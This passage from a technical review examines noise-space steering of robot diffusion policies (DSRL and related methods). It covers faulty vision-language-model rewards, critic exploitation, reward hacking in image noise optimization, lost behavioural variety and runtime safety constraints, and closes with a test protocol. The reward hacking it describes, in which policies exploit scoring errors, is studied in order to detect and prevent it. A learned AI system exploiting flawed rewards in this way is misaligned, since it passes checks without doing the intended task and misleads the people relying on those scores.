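The last selection rule is a sensible addition to the norm penalty, which by itself would allow all of the noise to point in one extreme direction. But the check on states depends on the accuracy of the dynamics model, and it covers only one action chunk ahead. A robot that drifts 1.5 cm per decision would pass it every time unless someone had also specified how far the arm may go.

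## What happens to behaviour the reward does not capture

Rewards for robots usually specify very little. In the cube task, the robot received a reward of 1 for getting the cube into the bowl, no matter how hard it dropped the cube or what it knocked on the way. Steering favours whichever of the base policy's actions lead to reward, and other parts of the robot's behaviour can change as a result.

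Optimizing the noise can go wrong in three ways. The reward may be wrong, such as when a camera system counts a cube balanced on the rim as a success. The reward may be right while the critic overestimates the value of some noise, so the noise policy keeps choosing it. Or both may be accurate and the robot may still lose something nobody measured, like a gentle release or a second route to the bowl. More practice tends to correct the critic, because the robot tries the overrated noise and receives no reward. It doesn't correct a wrong reward, since new trials are scored with the same error, and it won't restore behaviour that has no effect on the reward.

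### Steering with an unreliable reward

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, ran DSRL on a WidowX arm with rewards from vision-language models. After each episode, a model took the video and the instruction as input and scored the robot's progress from 1 to 5. One model was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained partly on robotics data. The other, RoboReward 8B, was the researchers' own, trained on about 45,000 scored episodes. In a third condition, a person gave a 1 for success and a 0 otherwise. Each noise policy trained for 6,000 steps and then had 20 trials per task:

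| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With the same robot, base policy and steering method, success on the monkey task ranged from 10% to 75% depending on the reward. The gap between the person and RoboReward 8B could be due to chance, since there were so few trials. The gap between the two reward models probably isn't, since Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.014.

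Some of Gemini's scores were badly wrong. It gave 5 out of 5 to an episode in which the arm collapsed beside the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 to an episode in which the drawer opened.

Rewarding failures by mistake does more harm when the base policy rarely succeeds. Suppose the policy opens a drawer 10% of the time, and the reward model rewards every success but also one failure in ten. Out of 100 episodes, 10 successes and 9 failures are rewarded, so almost half of the rewarded episodes are failures. If the base policy succeeds half the time, only 5 of the 55 rewarded episodes, or 9%, are failures.

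It also matters whether the mistakes follow a pattern. If the model accepts failures at random, any failed attempt earns 0.1 on average and a success earns 1, so the noise policy still learns to succeed, but more slowly. If the model always accepts an arm that collapses beside the handle, collapsing there earns as much as opening the drawer. If the base policy also collapses there more often than it succeeds, the noise policy will probably learn to collapse first. A support constraint doesn't help, because the base policy already produces this behaviour. It is unclear from the success rates in the table whether this happened with Gemini or whether the noise policy learned little from an erratic signal.

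In simulation, Lee and colleagues ran DSRL on three RoboMimic tasks with reward models of varying accuracy. More accurate rewards led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. A learned 1-to-5 progress score worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward, but a learned success-or-failure label did significantly worse.

Average accuracy can hide a weakness on a particular robot. RoboReward 8B was off by 0.67 points on average across the researchers' benchmark but by 1.39 on videos of one two-armed robot. Practice can also produce episodes unlike those the reward model learned from. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robometer* that reward models often have to judge such episodes, including failures that arise when a robot explores.

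They address this by training the reward model on failures as well as successes. The model learns which of two videos shows the better attempt, so nobody has to score a failure exactly. They also play parts of successful videos backwards to teach the model that undoing progress should lower the score. Lee and colleagues create failures by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or by cutting it off early. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points. For steering, recordings of the base policy's own failures would be a sensible addition, since the noise policy will choose among the same kinds of behaviour.

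None of these experiments shows whether steering exploits a faulty reward more or less than fine-tuning does, and no published robot study appears to have made a controlled comparison of the two trained on the same faulty reward. Because steering freezes the base policy's weights, it can't exploit the reward through behaviour the base policy can't produce, but how much protection this gives in practice is unknown.

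### Critics that fine-tuning exploits

*OGPO* describes in detail what happens when training optimizes heavily against an imperfect critic. In one experiment on RoboMimic's Square task, the actor and the critic each received either exact object positions or camera images. Training worked whenever the critic had exact positions, even if the actor had only images, but failed whenever the critic had to rely on images. The researchers suspect that image-based critics are less accurate, which gives the actor more errors to exploit.

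A noise policy is also trained to maximize its critic's estimates, so it can exploit the same errors, as DSRL's failure on the full noise of π0 suggested. DSRL also failed to converge in the image-based RoboMimic experiments when its replay buffer started without earlier data. A failed run doesn't prove exploitation, and DSRL has learned from images elsewhere. The main difference is that full fine-tuning can move towards an overrated action that the base policy would never produce, while steering can at worst pick the most overrated action that the base policy can produce.

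One of the remedies, conservative advantages, uses disagreement between critics. Suppose three critics estimate that an action is better than average by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The update uses the smallest value, 0.1. If the estimates are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, the critics disagree about whether the action is better than average, so the action has no effect on the update. The method greatly reduced the drop in performance at the start of practice and made image-based training more stable. Its designers built it for updates to the weights, but it could also work with several noise critics.

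### Speed at the expense of success

The same study describes a trade-off between finishing quickly and finishing reliably. The reward was −1 for every step until the task was complete. Early in training, successful episodes became much shorter. The success rate then oscillated on a precise tool-hanging task and levelled off on Transport.

The researchers treat this as a form of critic exploitation, but a perfect critic could cause it as well. Suppose an episode lasts at most 400 steps. A careful method takes 200 steps and always works, so it earns −200. A hasty method takes 100 steps and works 90% of the time, and its failures run to the full 400 steps. On average it earns

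0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × (−400) = −130

The hasty method is therefore optimal under this reward, even though it fails one time in ten. DSRL used the same kind of reward for π0 in simulation.

Even with a 1-or-0 reward, the discount factor favours speed. With chunks of four actions and γ = 0.99 per decision, the careful method takes 50 decisions and has a value of 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. The hasty one takes 25 and has a value of 0.9 × 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.70. Raising γ to 0.999 gives the careful method the higher value, 0.95 against 0.88, so the discount factor partly determines how careful the robot will be.

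Steering cannot make the robot move faster than the base policy's fastest actions. On Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, OGPO learned larger pushes than the base policy made and finished in fewer steps, while DSRL stayed closer to the base policy. But a base policy trained on data from several operators may include rushed movements, and a noise policy can learn to use only those.

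### A warning from image generation

People who optimized the noise of image generators ran into similar problems before DSRL existed. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) kept a generator frozen and adjusted its noise by gradient ascent, one image at a time, to raise a reward. They distinguish two kinds of reward hacking, in which images score highly without having the qualities the reward was supposed to measure. In the first kind, the optimization exploits a shortcut in the reward, but the images still look like ordinary outputs. In the second, the images no longer resemble anything the generator would normally produce.

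Their study concerns the second kind. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a "black duck" and rewarded brightness, the duck turned white within 50 steps of optimization. In a simpler test, they trained a diffusion model to generate points on a ring with an outer radius of 1.2, then rewarded closeness to a point nearly 2 units from the centre. After 1,000 steps, every sample had left the ring, although the model's weights had not changed.

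Tang and colleagues trace this to noise that a Gaussian would almost never produce. Checking the norm alone can miss such noise, because a vector of N ones has exactly the typical norm, √N, but its entries average 1 instead of roughly 0. Their test cuts the noise into short pieces, pairs by default, and checks that the pieces average close to zero and have the variances and correlations expected of Gaussian draws. It repeats the check on 100 random reorderings of the noise and keeps the lowest probability. Adding a similar penalty to the objective slowed the optimization slightly, but the animals matched their prompts much better.

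Rewards trained on human preferences caused fewer problems, but raising one such score without the penalty still lowered two others that were not being optimized. *MIRA* (2025) describes reward hacking as still a notable challenge for noise optimization in images too, despite measures such as this penalty.

The image result is only an analogy for robots. The image method optimized the starting noise and the fresh noise added at all 50 sampling steps, which gave it far more freedom than DSRL has, and it had no hard bound on the noise. A robot also observes the scene again after each action and can sometimes recover. But the duck example shows that a frozen generator's output can stop matching its instructions when only the noise changes.

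The noise test would need adapting for robots. When DSRL repeats 32 numbers across π0's chunk, the average of all 1,600 entries equals the average of those 32, so it typically lies about seven times further from zero than the average of 1,600 independent entries would. The test would often flag such noise, yet π0 performs well with it after training. Unlikely noise is a reason to look more closely at the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the behaviour is bad.

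### Frozen weights and lost variety

Simsir and Oguz tested whether steering preserves variety when the reward is indifferent to it. A point moves in a square with four goals, one towards each corner, and the reward treats all four alike. The base policy, a diffusion model trained on a million noisy example movements, reached all of them. They then trained several methods from this same policy:

| Method | Goals reached after training |
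|---|---|
| DSRL, entries within ±1.5 | One |
| DPPO, which changes the weights | Some of the four |
| LP-DS, limit 0.01 | Several, along looser paths |
| LP-DS, limit 0.05 | Several, along more direct paths |
| LP-DS, limit 0.1 | One |

DSRL can collapse to one goal even when the reward is correct. Suppose the critic estimates the values of the four goals at 8.00, 8.02, 7.99 and 8.01. The differences are only estimation error, but a policy that maximizes the estimate goes to the second goal every time. SAC's bonus for randomness does little to prevent this, because a policy can be random enough while varying only slightly around one choice. For example, if positive noise led to one goal and negative noise to another, a noise policy centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.24 would almost never reach the negative-noise goal.

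A second task, with obstacles and several routes around them, gave a similar result. DSRL converged on a single route. LP-DS kept many routes with a limit of 0.01, fewer with 0.05, and a narrow set with 0.3, but the tighter limits gave lower final performance. The usual limit for LP-DS is 0.35, well above the value at which it collapsed in the four-goal task. Limits may not be directly comparable between tasks, but the default doesn't guarantee variety.

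On Adroit's Pen task, Simsir and Oguz measured variety as action entropy. At states from the replay buffer, they drew many actions from the policy and measured the distance from each action to its near neighbours, with larger distances indicating higher entropy. Both steering methods lost entropy during training, DSRL more than LP-DS, while DPPO's entropy stayed close to the base policy's.

DPPO, which changed the policy's weights, preserved variety in behaviour better than the methods that froze them. This may be partly because DPPO learned less, since it usually needs much more practice and all methods had the same budget. A policy that has hardly changed will keep its variety. DPPO may also have started from a different base policy, as it did in the main Adroit comparison.

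Even so, the result suggests that freezing the weights does not necessarily preserve the policy's behaviour. All of the variety in the base policy's actions came from its random noise, which steering replaces. If the noise policy always outputs the same noise w in a given state, the robot will always take the same action there, even if the weights could still produce others.

Full fine-tuning can even widen the range of behaviour. On Push-T, the policy trained with *OGPO* retained a broad range of successful trajectories while pushing harder than the base policy. *OGPO* attributes this to training that narrows the actions in directions that affect the critic's estimate and leaves variation in other directions. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker, because it comes from two-dimensional projections of 64 actions per method at two moments of one task, and the text and caption are inconsistent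 about which direction the spread shrank in.

"Staying close to the base policy" can therefore mean using only actions it can produce or preserving the variety of its actions. DSRL does the first but may use very few of those actions. OGPO may preserve more of the variety while moving outside the base policy's range. Steering is easier to justify when unfamiliar movements are a concern, but perhaps not when the robot needs several working ways to do a task.

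Losing variety doesn't lower the success rate while conditions stay the same, but it can when they change. Suppose the base policy uses four routes equally often and an object blocks one of them. If the policy doesn't react to the object, it still succeeds on the other three, or 75% of the time. A steered policy that always takes the blocked route fails every time.

### Adding a rule while keeping the old task

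*Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing steering with fine-tuning under a changed reward. The researchers started with a diffusion policy that could drive a robot through a crowd to its destination while avoiding pedestrians. They added a penalty for breaking a local rule, such as keeping to the left of pedestrians, and measured success and travel time separately from the total reward. They compared DSRL with DPPO, ordinary residual learning and Policy Decorator, a residual method that limits the size of the correction.

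In simulation, DPPO and ordinary residual learning lost a lot of performance during training, though they later recovered some of it. DSRL learned the rules with almost no loss of success. In a harder scenario with 15 pedestrians and no added rule, DSRL's success fell slightly at the start and its travel time rose, but both recovered. Residual learning ended with a slightly higher total reward than DSRL.

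They then trained on a physical robot that moved among simulated pedestrians, for 500 episodes per method. Policy Decorator earned more reward than DSRL, so a comparison of reward alone would have favoured it, but its success rate dropped substantially under the keep-left rule and its trips took longer under both rules. DSRL kept success and travel time close to the base policy's.

The result supports steering when someone wants to add a preference to a policy that already works. The study doesn't test a faulty reward, because reaching the goal and avoiding collisions still counted towards the total reward. Slower and less stable learning may also have contributed to DPPO's losses. No real pedestrians took part, so the study can't show how people would react to the robot's early mistakes.

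### Explicit safety limits at run time

If people can state a requirement precisely, they don't have to hope that the base policy will respect it. INSPO, which searches for noise whose predicted movements meet explicit constraints, does this while the robot runs. Chen and colleagues counted the episodes with at least one violation:

| Test | Unsteered policy | Best of 32 samples | Correcting the action | INSPO |
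|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, two obstacles | 76% | 54% | 28% | 0% |
| Can, moving obstacle, can upright | 94% | 86% | 8% | 0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial, moving obstacle | 92% | 94% | 14% | 2% |
| Lifting a block, physical robot | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Too slow to test | 2 of 10 |

INSPO also kept most of the policy's original ability. On the Can task, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 98% for the unsteered policy without the constraints. Each simulated figure comes from 50 episodes, with INSPO adjusting 32 noise vectors at a time.

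Zero violations in 50 episodes is compatible with a true rate of about 6%, and two collisions in ten on the physical robot is too many for work near people. Chen and colleagues note that a robot may not follow its planned path exactly, so a safe plan can still end in a violation. If the base policy can't produce a safe action, the search can't find one, and the robot needs a separate fail-safe such as an emergency stop.

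The search also took an average of 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per decision on Push-T and Can, but about half a second with a one-step VLA on LIBERO, and the time varied a lot. It requires the obstacles' locations, and it would not detect that a steered robot had started to set cups down harder.

### A test protocol

These checks can run alongside ordinary training, and most of them reuse the same episodes.

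1. Before training, list what the robot should keep doing that the reward doesn't measure. Contact force, clearance from objects, the length of successful episodes and the choice of route are good candidates. Record them for the base policy with random noise, then for the steered policy from the same starting states.

2. If a model supplies the reward, have a person judge a sample of episodes too. Look especially at failures with high scores, and see whether they resemble each other. Repeat this during training, because steering changes which failures occur.

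3. At several checkpoints, run about 30 episodes and compare the critic's estimates with the returns the robot actually earned, discounted in the same way. Estimates that climb while returns stay flat point to the critic. Returns that climb while a person sees no improvement point to the reward.

4. Besides the noise norm and the variation across a chunk, track the average of the noise entries. Compare all three with an earlier checkpoint that worked well, since repeated noise will look unusual from the start.

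5. At a fixed set of saved states, draw about 50 actions from the base policy and 50 from the steered one, with the noise policy's own randomness switched on. Compare their spread, and count the distinct routes or grasps in full episodes. Then block the favourite route and see whether the robot finds another.

6. Put random noise back and repeat the episodes that went wrong. If the problem disappears, the noise policy is probably responsible. If it remains, suspect the base policy, the camera or the scene. Switching back partway through an episode can show which decisions matter, but the base policy may not recover from a state it has never seen.

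7. Choose the number of episodes according to the harm. Ruling out a violation rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 episodes without a single violation.

Returning to random noise is quick because the base policy is still in memory. Fine-tuning is also reversible if someone has kept the old weights, but it requires loading another copy of the model. Neither method undoes damage the robot has already caused.
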